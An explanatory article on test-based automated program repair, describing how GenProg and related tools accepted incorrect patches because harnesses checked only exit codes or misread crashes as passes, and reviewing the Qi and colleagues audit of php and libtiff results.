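# Program repair judged by exit codes, absence of crashes or missing output

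## How test-based repair decides that a bug is fixed

Automated program repair tools take a program with a known bug, edit its source code and return a patch, with no programmer involved. In one prominent family of tools, called generate-and-validate, the tool produces many candidate patches, runs the program's tests on each one, and accepts a candidate that passes. The test results guide the search and determine when it ends. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write a formal specification of what the program should do, since real projects often have tests but rarely have specifications.

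Test-based repair counts a bug as fixed when the patched program passes its tests, so the result is only as reliable as what those tests check. Some tests compare the program's output with a known correct answer. Others check only whether the program crashed, whether an output file exists, or which exit code the program returned, and a program can pass all of these checks without working correctly.

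### One repair, step by step

The best-studied example is GenProg, a repair system from the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) explains the system with a short C program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. When a is 0, the program correctly prints b, but a bug then lets it enter a loop that subtracts one number from the other until b reaches 0. Because a is 0, the loop subtracts 0 from b forever.

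GenProg needs two kinds of test. A failing test demonstrates the bug. In this example, the program should print 55 and stop when given the input (0, 55). Passing tests, which the unpatched program already satisfies, check behaviour that a patch has to keep, such as printing 21 for (1071, 1029). GenProg runs both kinds and logs the statements that each run executes. Statements that only the failing run executes are the most likely to be faulty, so GenProg makes most of its edits there. In this program, those statements are in the branch for a equal to 0.

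GenProg edits a program by deleting a statement or inserting a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program. The 2009 version could also swap two statements. The 2012 version dropped the swap, which had succeeded far less often, and added replacement, which deletes a statement and inserts a copy of another at the same spot. GenProg never writes a new statement. The approach relies on the assumption that a program that gets something wrong in one place often gets it right in another.

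Weimer and colleagues describe one candidate repair for the divisor program, gcd_2, that prints b and exits whatever the value of a. It passes the test that the original program fails, but on the other test it prints 1029 instead of 21. A better candidate passes both tests. It copies the `exit(0)` from the end of the program to just after the early print, but also adds an unnecessary subtraction. GenProg then removes every change that isn't needed to pass the tests, including the subtraction, so the final patch is one inserted line, `exit(0)`.

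This patch is correct, though it makes the program exit early with a success code, which in most other places would be a way of skipping the work. The edit looks the same in either case, so test-based repair must rely on the tests alone to tell a fix from an evasion.

Between the first candidate and the last, GenProg runs genetic programming, a search that imitates evolution. It keeps a population of candidates (40 in the published experiments), scores them, favours the high scorers, recombines and mutates them, and repeats for up to ten generations. The score is a weighted count of passed tests:

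score = W₊ × (originally passing tests that the candidate passes) + W₋ × (originally failing tests that it passes)

In the 2009 experiments, W₊ was 1 and W₋ was 10, so on the two divisor tests the unpatched program scores 1, gcd_2 scores 10 and the real repair scores 11. A candidate that does not compile scores 0. The search stops at the first candidate that passes every test, or when it runs out of time or generations.

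In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues scaled GenProg up to programs with millions of lines. GenProg now stored each candidate as a short list of edits instead of a full copy of the program. To save time, it scored candidates on all the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones, and ran the full suite only on candidates that passed every test in that sample. Fixing a failing test now counted twice as much as keeping a passing one, down from ten times as much.

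The score gives less guidance than the formula suggests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that most bugs in the 2012 study came with a single failing test. For those bugs, the unpatched program passes every test but one, and the score can't reward an edit that gets closer to passing the last one. Genetic search can then easily turn into random search, and the first edit that passes the failing test without breaking any other is accepted as the repair.

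### Three layers between a run and a verdict

In *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches*, Long (2018) distinguishes three pieces of software involved in deciding whether a patch passes. A test case, such as a script for the php interpreter or a web request for a server, exercises some piece of functionality. A test script runs the program on test cases and reports success or failure. The test harness, which is part of the repair system, runs the test script on the patched program and turns the result into the yes or no that the search uses. As Long understands it, the developers of each project wrote the test cases and test scripts to check code written by people, while the GenProg team wrote the harnesses.

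Information can go missing at every layer, starting with the test case. *GenProg*, a journal paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, also from 2012, tests for a security hole in the web server lighttpd with a known attack that makes the server send back the machine's password file. The test passes if the contents of the file do not come back, so a server that sends nothing at all also passes. The paper describes the same problem in a variant of another web server, which survives a malicious request only because it no longer processes any requests. The remedy there is an ordinary test that fetches a page and compares it with the expected copy.

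A test script may not use all the information a test case provides. In the 2012 study, most of the scripts for libtiff, a library with tools for processing image files, ran a tool on an image and checked only the exit code. A tool that wrote the wrong image, or no image, would still pass if it returned the expected exit code.

GenProg's test harness for php recorded a crash as a pass. It took the status number that the operating system returns for a finished process, shifted it right by eight bits, and treated zero as a pass. On Linux, the exit code is in the upper of the status number's two low bytes, and the number of a fatal signal is in the lower one, so the shift discards the signal. A test script that ends with exit code 1 produces the status 256, which shifts to 1, a failure. A segmentation fault, which is signal 11, produces the status 11, or 139 if the system also saves a memory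 dump, and both shift to 0.

### What a finished process leaves behind

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an observation as anything about a run that a tester can discern and give a meaning to, including database contents, execution time, power consumption and heat. Five observations matter most for a repair harness on an ordinary computer. The last column of the table gives their values for a null program, which returns 0 at once and does nothing else.

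| Observation | Where the value comes from | Value for a null program |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | The program itself | 0, the success code |
| Death by signal | The operating system | None |
| Printed output | The program itself | Empty |
| Files written | The program itself | None |
| Time taken | The system clock | Close to zero |

A test that checks only exit code, signals and running time can't distinguish the null program from a correct one. Only a check on the contents of the output or files can catch it. If a test requires only that a file with a certain name exists, an empty file passes.

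Many test scripts depend on the exit code. The GNU documentation on program termination describes it as a value from 0 to 255 that the exiting process passes to its parent, most commonly 0 for success and 1 for failure. It recommends using the code only for very broad information. Programs that perform comparisons follow a different convention. According to the Linux manual page *wait(2)*, the parent receives the lowest eight bits of the number the child process passed to `exit` or returned from its main function, so a program that passes 256 reports 0.

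The program under test chooses its own exit code, and the operating system does not check that code against what the program did. This causes little harm in ordinary development, because a programmer who writes `exit(0)` usually intends to report success. But a repair search edits the program that supplies the exit code. If the source contains an `exit(0)` or a `return 0` anywhere, GenProg can copy it into the path of the failing test.

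Termination by a signal is harder to fake because the operating system records it. But a patch can still avoid it without fixing the bug, by exiting before the faulty line or by deleting the feature that contains that line.

### Oracles and weak proxies

A test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a program's behaviour is acceptable. Barr and colleagues define it as a function that takes what a tester did to a system and what the tester then observed, and returns true or false. An oracle that compares printed output with the expected answer depends on what the program is for. An implicit oracle relies instead on general knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as that segmentation faults and buffer overflows are almost always errors. It is easy to build and suits fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program random inputs to try to make it crash. Barr and colleagues warn that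 implicit oracles are not universal, because a crash can be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes.

Qi and colleagues introduced the term "weak proxy" for an acceptance test that checks a weaker property than correct output, such as an exit code of 0. Whether a check is a weak proxy depends on how it is used. Checking that the program did not crash is a sensible oracle for a fuzzer, which looks for crashes, but it is a weak proxy when a repair system uses it as evidence that a patched image converter still converts images. According to Long, GenProg's set-up would accept `int main() { return 0; }` as a fix for any bug in php or libtiff.

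### Accepted, plausible, correct

Much confusion about repair results comes from conflating three degrees of success. An accepted patch passes the harness. A plausible patch gives correct output on every input in the test suite. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps the intended behaviour on other inputs too. Passing the harness shows only that a patch is accepted. Establishing plausibility requires rerunning the patched program and comparing its outputs with the correct ones, which takes a stronger oracle than the harness used. Establishing correctness requires reading the code, writing new tests, or both.

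Patches fall short of these standards for two separate reasons, both illustrated by gcd_2, the candidate that prints b and exits. Suppose the suite contains only the input (0, 55) and compares the output with 55. gcd_2 passes, and its output is right on every input in the suite, so it is plausible. It is still incorrect, and the suite fails to detect this because it has too few inputs. Now suppose the suite contains both inputs and a hundred more, but checks only that the program ends in time with exit code 0. gcd_2 passes again, even though it is not plausible, since it prints 1029 on an input in the suite whose correct answer is 21. This suite has plenty of inputs but checks too little on each, and it would also accept a program that prints nothing and exits with code 0.

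Too few inputs and weak checks need different remedies. In 2009, Weimer and colleagues used GenProg to repair nullhttpd, a web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which submit data. Without a test for legitimate POST requests, GenProg produced a patch that disabled them, and the server answered every one with an error page. With that test in the suite, GenProg found a patch that kept the feature. One more input was enough because the tests checked the server's responses. Adding inputs to the exit-code suite above would not help, since a null program would pass those tests too. That suite needs a stronger oracle, meaning one that rejects more wrong behaviour on the same inputs.

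In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. Of the 55 repairs, 28 were in php and 17 in libtiff. The team had collected the bugs by searching each project's history for versions that passed tests an earlier version failed. That method also picks up deliberate changes in what a program does. Qi and colleagues later counted 36 such changes among the 105, with no actual bug to fix.

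The companion journal paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues defines a repair as a patch that causes the program to pass a set of test cases, so the 55 "repaired" bugs are those with an accepted patch. When the team let every search run to its end, GenProg produced 318 distinct patches for them. The team compared two repairs with the human fixes in detail, but reported that it had not inspected all 318 by hand and left a study of patch quality to future work. Three years later, Qi and colleagues re-ran the published patches and found that most of the 55 bugs had none that was even plausible.

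## What a passing check can establish in theory

Any repair system whose harness checks little about each run risks accepting patches that are not even plausible. A short argument shows why, and which improvements to a test suite can help.

### The observation argument

Let p be a program and t a test input. Write obs(p, t) for everything the harness reads when p runs on t, which may be only the exit code, or the exit code together with the printed output. A repair reward, meaning the score that guides the search, is some function f of those readings over the n inputs in the suite:

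R(p) = f(obs(p, t₁), obs(p, t₂), …, obs(p, tₙ))

GenProg's weighted count of passed tests has this form. The harness turns each reading into a pass or a fail, and f adds up the weights of the passed tests.

Suppose two programs, p and q, satisfy obs(p, t) = obs(q, t) for every input t in the suite. Then the function f receives the same n arguments for both, so R(p) = R(q). This holds for every f, so reweighting the tests cannot distinguish p from q, and neither can a better search algorithm that works from R alone.

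Suppose the harness reads only the exit code and passes a test when the code is 0. The null program returns 0 on every input, so it gets the same maximum reward as a correct program, no matter how many inputs are added to the suite.

Some tests expect a failure code, such as those that give a tool a malformed file. A single such test rejects the null program, but not a program that computes the right exit code for each file and then writes nothing. More inputs still have some value under an exit-code check, because they can expose patches that crash or report an error on particular files. The argument also depends on the assumptions that runs are repeatable and that the patched program can't tamper with the harness.

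*Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair* (Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues, 2017) speeds up repair by grouping programs into test-equivalence classes. The members of a class either all pass a given test or all fail it, so running one member gives the result for the whole class. In the paper's example, the repair tool could build 56,243 modifications of a wrong condition in libtiff. On the test that exposed the bug, each modification produced one of five sequences of true and false values, so five runs were enough. Covering the full suite of 78 tests took 103 runs, compared with 907,457 for trying the candidates separately.

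Mechtaev and colleagues treat this as a saving, but it also shows how little one test can contribute to a search. The failing test sorts 56,243 candidates into at most five groups, however closely the harness inspects the output, because candidates in the same group run identically on that input. A different input may split the groups, but under the exit-code check above, no input can distinguish the null program from a correct program that returns 0.

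### Ordering oracles by what they reject

Barr and colleagues classify automated oracles by the source of the information they use. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification. A derived oracle checks it against information from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or regularities in past runs. An implicit oracle, such as "it must not crash", uses neither. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey collected, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived ones and 76 implicit ones. The remaining 56 dealt with testing when no automated oracle exists.

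These categories don't determine how strong an oracle is. A formal specification that requires only that an output file exist rejects very little. A derived oracle based on an earlier version of a buggy program may enforce the wrong behavior, since the earlier version often contains the same bug.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) provides a way to compare the strength of oracles. It defines an oracle as a predicate over a test and a program, and oracle data as the part of the program's state that the oracle reads. An oracle is complete if it passes every correct run, and sound if every run it passes is correct. An exit-code check is complete for any program whose correct runs all return 0. An oracle that passes everything is also complete, and Staats and colleagues point out that an earlier formal framework for testing allowed such an oracle. A pass proves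 correct behaviour on an input only if the oracle is sound. Staats and colleagues add that practical oracles are rarely sound, because they may observe only some of the outputs.

One oracle is at least as powerful as another on a set of tests if the second passes every test that the first passes. Let E be the check that the exit code is 0, and let E+O be the check that the exit code is 0 and the printed output matches the expected answer. Every run that passes E+O also passes E, so E+O is at least as powerful as E, and any patch that passes the whole suite under E+O also passes it under E. Any other patches that pass the suite under E return 0 on every test but fail to print the expected answer on at least one.

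This depends on keeping the exit-code check. An oracle that checks only printed output is neither stronger nor weaker than E, because a program that prints the right answer and returns 1 passes the output check and fails E, while the null program fails the output check and passes E. An output comparison can therefore let in wrong patches that E would have stopped, but only if it replaces E rather than being added to it.

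The test inputs can also affect which of two oracles is more powerful. Staats and colleagues give a small program that sets a variable x on one branch and y on the other, both to wrong values. An oracle that checks x is stronger than one that checks y when a test takes the first branch, and weaker when it takes the second.

Another of their examples compares using more inputs with using a better oracle. A program loops forever, reading a number on each pass, and should output the number from the previous pass. A bug doubles the number as the program stores it, so the wrong value reaches the output one pass later. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. A suite of all 100 one-pass tests never detects the bug if the oracle checks only the output, but always detects it if the oracle also checks the stored value. A single randomly chosen two-pass test detects it with probability 0.99 from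 the output alone.

A weak oracle can sometimes detect an error if the input makes the error affect something the oracle checks. This can happen when a program wrongly doubles a number, since the wrong value eventually shows up in the program's behavior. But if a patch always returns 0, no input can reveal its errors through the exit code.

### The divisor program under two oracles

The greatest-common-divisor example from Weimer and colleagues shows how this affects a search. The table lists scores for five versions of the program on the two original tests, using GenProg's 2009 weights of 10 for the failing test and 1 for the passing one. The exit-code oracle requires code 0 within a time limit, and the output oracle also requires the right number.

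| Version | Run on (0, 55) | Run on (1071, 1029) | Score by exit code | Score by exit code and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Prints 55, never ends | Prints 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Null program | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | 11 | 0 |
| gcd_2 | Prints 55 | Prints 1029 | 11 | 10 |
| Silent exit when a is 0 | Prints nothing | Prints 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Correct repair | Prints 55 | Prints 21 | 11 | 11 |

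Four versions tie for the top score under the exit-code oracle, but only one is correct. GenProg stops at the first candidate with a full score, so its result depends on the order in which it tries them. Only the correct repair scores 11 under the output oracle. The original program fails the first test under both oracles because it never ends.

The most worrying case is the silent exit, which replaces the early print statement with a copy of `exit(0)`. The 2012 version of GenProg can make this kind of replacement in a single edit. The correct repair inserts the same `exit(0)` just after the print statement. Both edits fall where GenProg searches first, so their location gives no reason to prefer one over the other. More tests with `a` equal to 0 wouldn't distinguish them either, unless something checks the output.

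GenProg's clean-up step has the same problem, because it uses the same score to decide which edits are unnecessary. Suppose one edit in a candidate made the program exit and another restored missing output. Under an exit-code oracle, the second edit would not affect the score, so the clean-up would remove it.

### How often an accepted patch is correct

A check's failure to distinguish right patches from wrong ones would matter less if right ones were common. Long and Rinard (2016) counted both kinds in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They studied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which can build new conditions and substitute values as well as copy statements. They used the 69 genuine bugs in GenProg's set of 105 and searched 16 versions of the search space for each bug.

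For 45 of the 69 bugs, no version of the space contained a correct patch, and no bug had more than four in any space. Outside php, the parts of the spaces that the systems explored typically held hundreds of times as many plausible patches (those that pass the tests) as correct ones, and up to a thousand times as many. For php the ratio was in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, compared with 78 for libtiff. That seems likely, although the projects differ in other ways too.

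These patches had passed tests that came with the correct output for every input. A harness that checked only part of what those tests check would have accepted all of these patches and probably many more.

The result is similar for a Java collection. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers validate patches, cites 1,988 plausible patches from a tool called PraPR, of which 83 (about 4%) were labelled correct.

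The effect of the oracle is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a search space has 10,000 candidates, of which 2 are correct. An exit-code check accepts 500 of them and an output comparison accepts 20, and each accepts both correct patches. If the search returns an accepted patch at random, the chance that it is correct is:

- with no test at all, 2 / 10,000 = 0.02%
- with the exit-code check, 2 / 500 = 0.4%
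- with the output comparison, 2 / 20 = 10%

Passing the exit-code check makes a patch twenty times as likely to be correct, but the returned patch is still wrong 249 times out of 250. A developer reading accepted patches in random order would reach the first correct one at number 167 on average, compared with number 7 if the check also compared outputs.

Assuming a random pick is a simplification, but not a large one for GenProg, whose genetic search did no better than random search in an earlier comparison that Long and Rinard cite. Assuming that a correct patch exists is more generous. For 45 of the 69 bugs, the search space contains no correct patch, so every accepted patch is wrong, and a weak check leads the tool to report a repair when it should report a failure.

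Giving the search more candidate patches can reduce the number of bugs it repairs correctly. Prophet's standard search space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The largest space contained correct patches for 24 bugs, but the first patch to pass was correct for only 6. For 11 others a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining 7 Prophet found no passing patch within its 12-hour limit.

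### Weimer's formula and three test programs

In a keynote to a conference on search-based software engineering, Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, put the dependence on tests into a formula:

Repair_Quality = min(Technique, Test Suite)

Weimer was first author on the 2009 GenProg paper, so this was partly a judgement on his own system. Techniques and test suites have no common scale, so the formula works as a rule of thumb that once the tests are the weaker part, a better technique doesn't give better repairs. Long and Rinard even got fewer correct repairs when they used a richer search space with the same tests.

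In the same talk, Weimer proposed three questions to ask of any test before using it for repair: whether the empty program can pass it, whether an infinite loop can, and whether a program that always crashes with a segmentation fault can. He gave two examples of tests that should worry a repair researcher, one that passes if the program finishes within 10 seconds and one that passes if a particular bad string is absent from the output. The table gives the answers for those two tests and two others, assuming that the loop and the crashing program print nothing.

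| Test passes if | Null program | Infinite loop | Always-crashing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes within 10 seconds | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A bad string is absent from the output | Passes | Passes, if the harness stops it and then reads the output | Passes |
| It returns exit code 0 within a time limit | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| It returns exit code 0 and prints the expected, non-empty text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

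These answers assume that the test harness works. With GenProg's php harness, which misread crashes, the always-crashing program would have passed the exit-code test as well. Time limits can also fail. Weimer reports that GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so passed a check on processor use meant to catch infinite loops.

The questions take almost no effort to ask. If the answer to the first is yes, meaning the null program passes every test in a suite, then by the observation argument passing the suite is no evidence that a patched program does any of its work. Answering no to all three proves much less, because a single test that runs the divisor program on (0, 55) and requires the output 55 rejects all three programs but still accepts gcd_2.

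### Information from outside the tests

The observation argument shows a limit on what a search can learn from the reward. But a repair system may also use information that isn't in the reward to choose well among patches with equal scores, so Weimer's formula underestimates what such a system can do.

Mechtaev and colleagues give a toy example in which a program should count the odd numbers from 1 to i, but the condition that decides which numbers to count is wrong. The only test starts with i = 4 and requires a final count of 2. Three of five possible conditions pass: "i is odd", "i is even" and "i is greater than 2". Each is true for two of the four numbers, so even a strict check on the count can't separate them on this input. Their method also gives every candidate a score in advance and returns the passing candidate with the lowest score, which in this example is the correct "i is odd".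 A second test with i = 3 would also rule out the two wrong conditions, since the right count is then 2 and both give 1. If the tests checked only the exit code, no value of i would rule them out, and the choice would depend entirely on the score.

In a toy case, the designer can choose costs that favour the right answer, but Prophet has to learn its preferences from patches that human developers wrote. It extracts features of how each patch changes the code and how the patch relates to the surrounding code, then fits a model that estimates how likely a patch is to be correct. Long and Rinard estimated how much Prophet's ranking helps a developer who reads up to ten accepted patches per bug and stops at the first correct one. In the standard search space, for programs other than php, the developer would find correct patches for 2.1 bugs on average by reading in random order and for 5 by reading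 in Prophet's order. For php, the figures were 10.4 and 11.

Ranking patches by how closely they resemble good patches from the past helped most where the tests had ruled out the fewest candidates. Resemblance is weaker evidence than seeing the right output, and the ranking can't help when the search space contains no correct patch.

Another option is to forbid edits that usually evade the check. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, listed generic edits that a search may not make and added these rules to GenProg and SPR. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* describes the same approach in jGenProg2, a Java tool that also uses genetic programming. There, the rules cut the number of plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29. In the invented example above, a rule that removed 400 of the wrong patches and neither of the correct ones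 would raise the chance of a correct result under the exit-code check from 0.4% to 2%.

Such rules are based on assumptions about what good patches look like, which can be wrong in a particular case. For example, a ban on all inserted exits would block many null programs, but also the correct repair of the divisor program.

Human review brings in the most outside information, because a developer can read the source and may know what the program is for. It isn't a perfect oracle either. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, described by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five independent judgements for each patch. The five judgements were unanimous for 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the projects, and maintainers might have agreed more often. Review also takes time, and the weaker the automated check, the more wrong patches each reviewer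 has to examine.

### When a stronger oracle rejects a valid patch

A stronger oracle in this ordering accepts fewer patches, but the patches it rejects aren't necessarily wrong. Staats and colleagues compare only complete oracles, and they acknowledge that real ones fall short of completeness. They give the example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects a program that prints 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the application. Program repair adds another source of this problem, because people often write the stronger tests while looking at the developer's fix. Such tests can require incidental details of that fix, and Wu and colleagues report cases where they did.

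Wu and colleagues also distinguish two uses of added tests. When extra tests filter a fixed list of patches, the accepted set can only stay the same or shrink. When they are used during the search, they also change which candidates the system generates and how far it gets before time runs out. They could slow the search, because each promising candidate takes longer to test, but they could also speed it up. Long and Rinard point out that a stronger suite can discard a wrong patch at the first failing test, while a weak suite has to run to the end before accepting it.

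In the invented example, suppose the output comparison is too strict and rejects one of the two correct patches. It then accepts 19 patches, one of them correct, so the chance that an accepted patch is correct falls from 10% to about 5%. That is still far above the 0.4% (2 in 500) for the exit-code check. If the comparison rejects both correct patches, all 18 patches it accepts are wrong, and the exit-code check is the better filter.

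## Re-running published patches for php and libtiff

Qi and colleagues could check GenProg's 2012 results because the GenProg team had published nearly everything they needed: the patches from ten runs on each bug, the source code and tests of each program, the harnesses, and a downloadable virtual machine. The audit also covered two systems that build on GenProg and use its tests. RSRepair replaces the genetic search with a random one. AE considers only single-edit patches and tests all of them except those it recognises as equivalent to one it has already tested. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for the patches of PAR, another well-known system, but never obtained them.

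They applied each archived patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the inputs in its test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. RSRepair's archive had patches from 100 runs per bug, and according to Long, the audit examined the first five for each bug.

### What the audit counted

| System | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Bugs with an accepted patch | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
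|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

About a quarter of GenProg's accepted patches were plausible, meaning that they gave the right output on all the inputs the harness had used to accept them. For 37 of the 55 bugs reported as repaired, no published patch was plausible.

These figures can't be used to rank the three systems, because the systems weren't tested on the same bugs. GenProg and AE attempted all 105 bugs in the benchmark, while RSRepair's developers chose 24 from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly repaired. GenProg's total also includes up to ten patches per bug, which gives more weight to the bugs it "repaired" most often.

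Qi and colleagues judged correctness by reading every plausible patch in context. For each patch they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that the patch fails and the developers' corrected version passes. Readers can run these tests to check the judgments for bias, which matters because two of the four auditors, Long and Rinard, were also building the competing systems SPR and Prophet.

The count of correct patches may even be too high. One of GenProg's two correct patches is for python, whose developers had deliberately removed support for two-digit years. GenProg's patch removes the same code as the developers did, but there was no bug to fix. RSRepair and AE get credit for the same change.

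Qi and colleagues also examined the patches that the original 2009 version of GenProg generated for 11 bugs. The patches for nine of the bugs were incorrect, some because of weak proxies and others because the test suites had too few inputs. The two correct patches were for small example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

GenProg's search stops at the first candidate that passes, so a lax harness can end it before it reaches a correct patch. An audit of accepted patches therefore can't show how many bugs GenProg would have repaired with a reliable harness. To find out, Qi and colleagues separately reran the searches with corrected scripts.

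### Most of the loss came from two programs

The paper's figures for php conflict. It reports 196 php patches in GenProg's archive, of which 29 are plausible, leaving 167 that are not. It then says that only 138 of those 167 are implausible, and that php and libtiff together account for 322 of the 414 patches. Libtiff had 155 patches, so that total implies 167 php patches, not 196. The 138 and the 322 are each too low by 29, as if someone had subtracted the plausible php patches one time too many.

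The paper's overall totals fit the higher count. GenProg had 304 implausible patches, exactly the sum of 167 for php and 137 for libtiff. If php had only 138, the other 29 would have to come from programs in which the paper describes no fault that could explain them. The table below therefore uses 196 php patches, and its figures for other programs are the totals minus php and libtiff.

| System | Plausible, php | Plausible, libtiff | Plausible, other programs |
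|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 29 of 196 | 18 of 155 | 63 of 63 |
| RSRepair | Included under other programs | 5 of 75 | 39 of 45 |
| AE | 7 of 22 | 5 of 17 | 15 of 15 |

In the six programs other than php and libtiff, every GenProg and AE patch was plausible, so the audit itself is unlikely to have caused the failures. Old test suites can break for reasons unrelated to a patch. For example, Weimer found tests in large open-source projects that pass only before 31 December 2012, or only if the files in a directory have particular modification times. If such problems had caused the failures, they should have affected some of the other six programs too.

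RSRepair had six implausible patches outside libtiff, possibly because whether some of them pass their tests depends on the machine. Qi and colleagues found that patches often remove code that initialises a variable, and such a patch may pass its tests in one environment and fail in another.

A test suite can be too weak because it doesn't check output properly or because it has too few inputs, and the table also separates these two problems. GenProg's 63 patches for the other programs gave the right output on every input in their suites, but only three were correct, all for the python change. Those suites had too few inputs to expose what was wrong with the other 60.

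RSRepair and AE inherited much of GenProg's testing infrastructure, so the results for the three systems aren't independent confirmations. The audit also doesn't show how common such faults are elsewhere, since it covers one benchmark of eight C programs. Because php and libtiff supplied 45 of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, the same two faults could have caused a much smaller loss on a benchmark with a different mix of programs.

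Other researchers were also studying weak tests at about the same time. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes an experiment that ran new implementations of GenProg and of a tool that only deletes code on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. The deletion tool was meant to find "under-specified" bugs, whose tests cover little of the program and have poor assertions.

### The patched interpreter ran its own test script

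The php developers' test script is itself a php program, so something has to interpret it. GenProg's harness used the interpreter that GenProg had just patched. For each test, the process was as follows:

1. GenProg edits the php source code and builds a new interpreter.
2. The harness uses this interpreter to run the test script, `php-helper.php`.
3. The script starts the same patched interpreter a second time, on the test file.
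4. The script decides whether the test passed and reports the result in its exit code, with 0 for success.
5. The harness takes the status that the operating system returns, shifts it right by eight bits, and accepts the result if what remains is 0.

If a patch breaks only the feature under test, the test goes wrong in step 3 and the script, which is still working, reports a failure. But a patch that does more damage may break the interpreter in step 2, so that the script reports nothing. A patch that badly damages php could therefore score better than one that damages it slightly.

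The observation argument assumes that the patched program can't interfere with the harness, but the patched php could. The suite had thousands of tests with known correct outputs, but these didn't help when the script that compared the outputs wasn't running properly.

The table shows what the harness did for each way a process could end. The upper byte of the status holds the exit code, and the lower byte records any fatal signal.

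| How the run ends | Upper byte | Lower byte | Status | After the shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script finds a failed test and exits with code 1 | 00000001 | 00000000 | 256 | 1 | Fail |
| The patch forces an exit with code 0 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Segmentation fault, no memory dump | 00000000 | 00001011 | 11 | 0 | Pass |
| Segmentation fault, with memory dump | 00000000 | 10001011 | 139 | 0 | Pass |
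| Segmentation fault, reported by a shell | 10001011 | 00000000 | 35584 | 139 | Fail |

The last row arises because the harness started php with the C function `system`, which launches a shell to run a command. If the shell runs php as a separate process and waits for it, the shell survives a php crash and exits normally. By convention, its exit code is then 128 plus the signal number, which is 139 (128 + 11) for a segmentation fault. This number goes in the upper byte, where the shift preserves it, so the harness correctly records a failure.

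However, a shell given a single simple command can replace itself with that command. The harness then waits for php directly, and the signal number stays in the lower byte, which the shift discards. The virtual machine for the 2012 experiments ran the Linux distribution Fedora 13, according to the benchmark website *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. Fedora's standard shell, Bash, usually replaces itself in this way. That fits the reports from Qi and colleagues and from GenProg's developers that crashes could count as passes.

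Weimer described the problem in his 2013 keynote, two years before the audit appeared. According to his slides, php's test harness and GenProg's wrapper around it sometimes disagreed about the bit shifting. GenProg's fix was to "always segfault", which registered as a passed test. He presented this as a lesson about integrating a repair tool with a real project, and did not say how many patches were affected. He also asked who would be responsible for such a failure if a company had deployed the tool.

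The answer isn't obvious, because each piece of software works in its usual setting. The php script is reliable when a working interpreter runs it, and the shift correctly extracts the exit code of a process that ended normally. GenProg's harness should have first checked that the process had ended normally, which a standard C macro does, and it should have run the script with an unpatched interpreter.

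AE's harness no longer shifted the status, so it counted a segmentation fault as a failure, but 15 of AE's 22 php patches were still implausible. Removing the shift does not catch a patch that forces an exit with code 0, because the status is 0 with or without the shift.

ManyBugs, a later and larger benchmark from GenProg's developers, also dropped the shift. Long reports that GenProg was then credited with repairing 20 of the 44 php bugs that appear in both benchmarks, down from 28, and attributes the fall to this correction. That is still four times the five php bugs with a plausible patch in the 2012 archive. Some of the 20 may be new plausible repairs, because the experiments were rerun, but the ManyBugs harness still used the patched interpreter to run the test script.

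### Test scripts that check only libtiff's exit code

The libtiff problem is simpler and lies in the project's own test scripts. There are 78 scripts, one for each test case, and 73 of them check only that the libtiff tool returns 0. Of GenProg's 155 accepted libtiff patches, 137 (88%) gave wrong output on at least one input in the suite. Only 3 of the 17 libtiff bugs that GenProg reportedly repaired had a plausible patch.

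RSRepair did even worse. Only 5 of its 75 libtiff patches in the audit were plausible, and all five were for the same bug.

The benchmark's developers collected bugs by looking for versions that passed tests an earlier version had failed, which probably made this worse. A version that writes the wrong colours and returns 0 passes a script that checks only the exit code, so a bug of that kind would rarely enter the benchmark. The libtiff bugs in the benchmark were therefore likely to be ones whose visible symptom is a bad exit code, such as an error code on a valid image, and a patch can remove that symptom by forcing the tool to return 0.

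A weak check doesn't always lead to an implausible patch. One test script for gmp, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, didn't check part of the output, but both of GenProg's gmp patches were plausible. Two patches are too few to say much about how often this happens.

### A one-line program that both set-ups accepted

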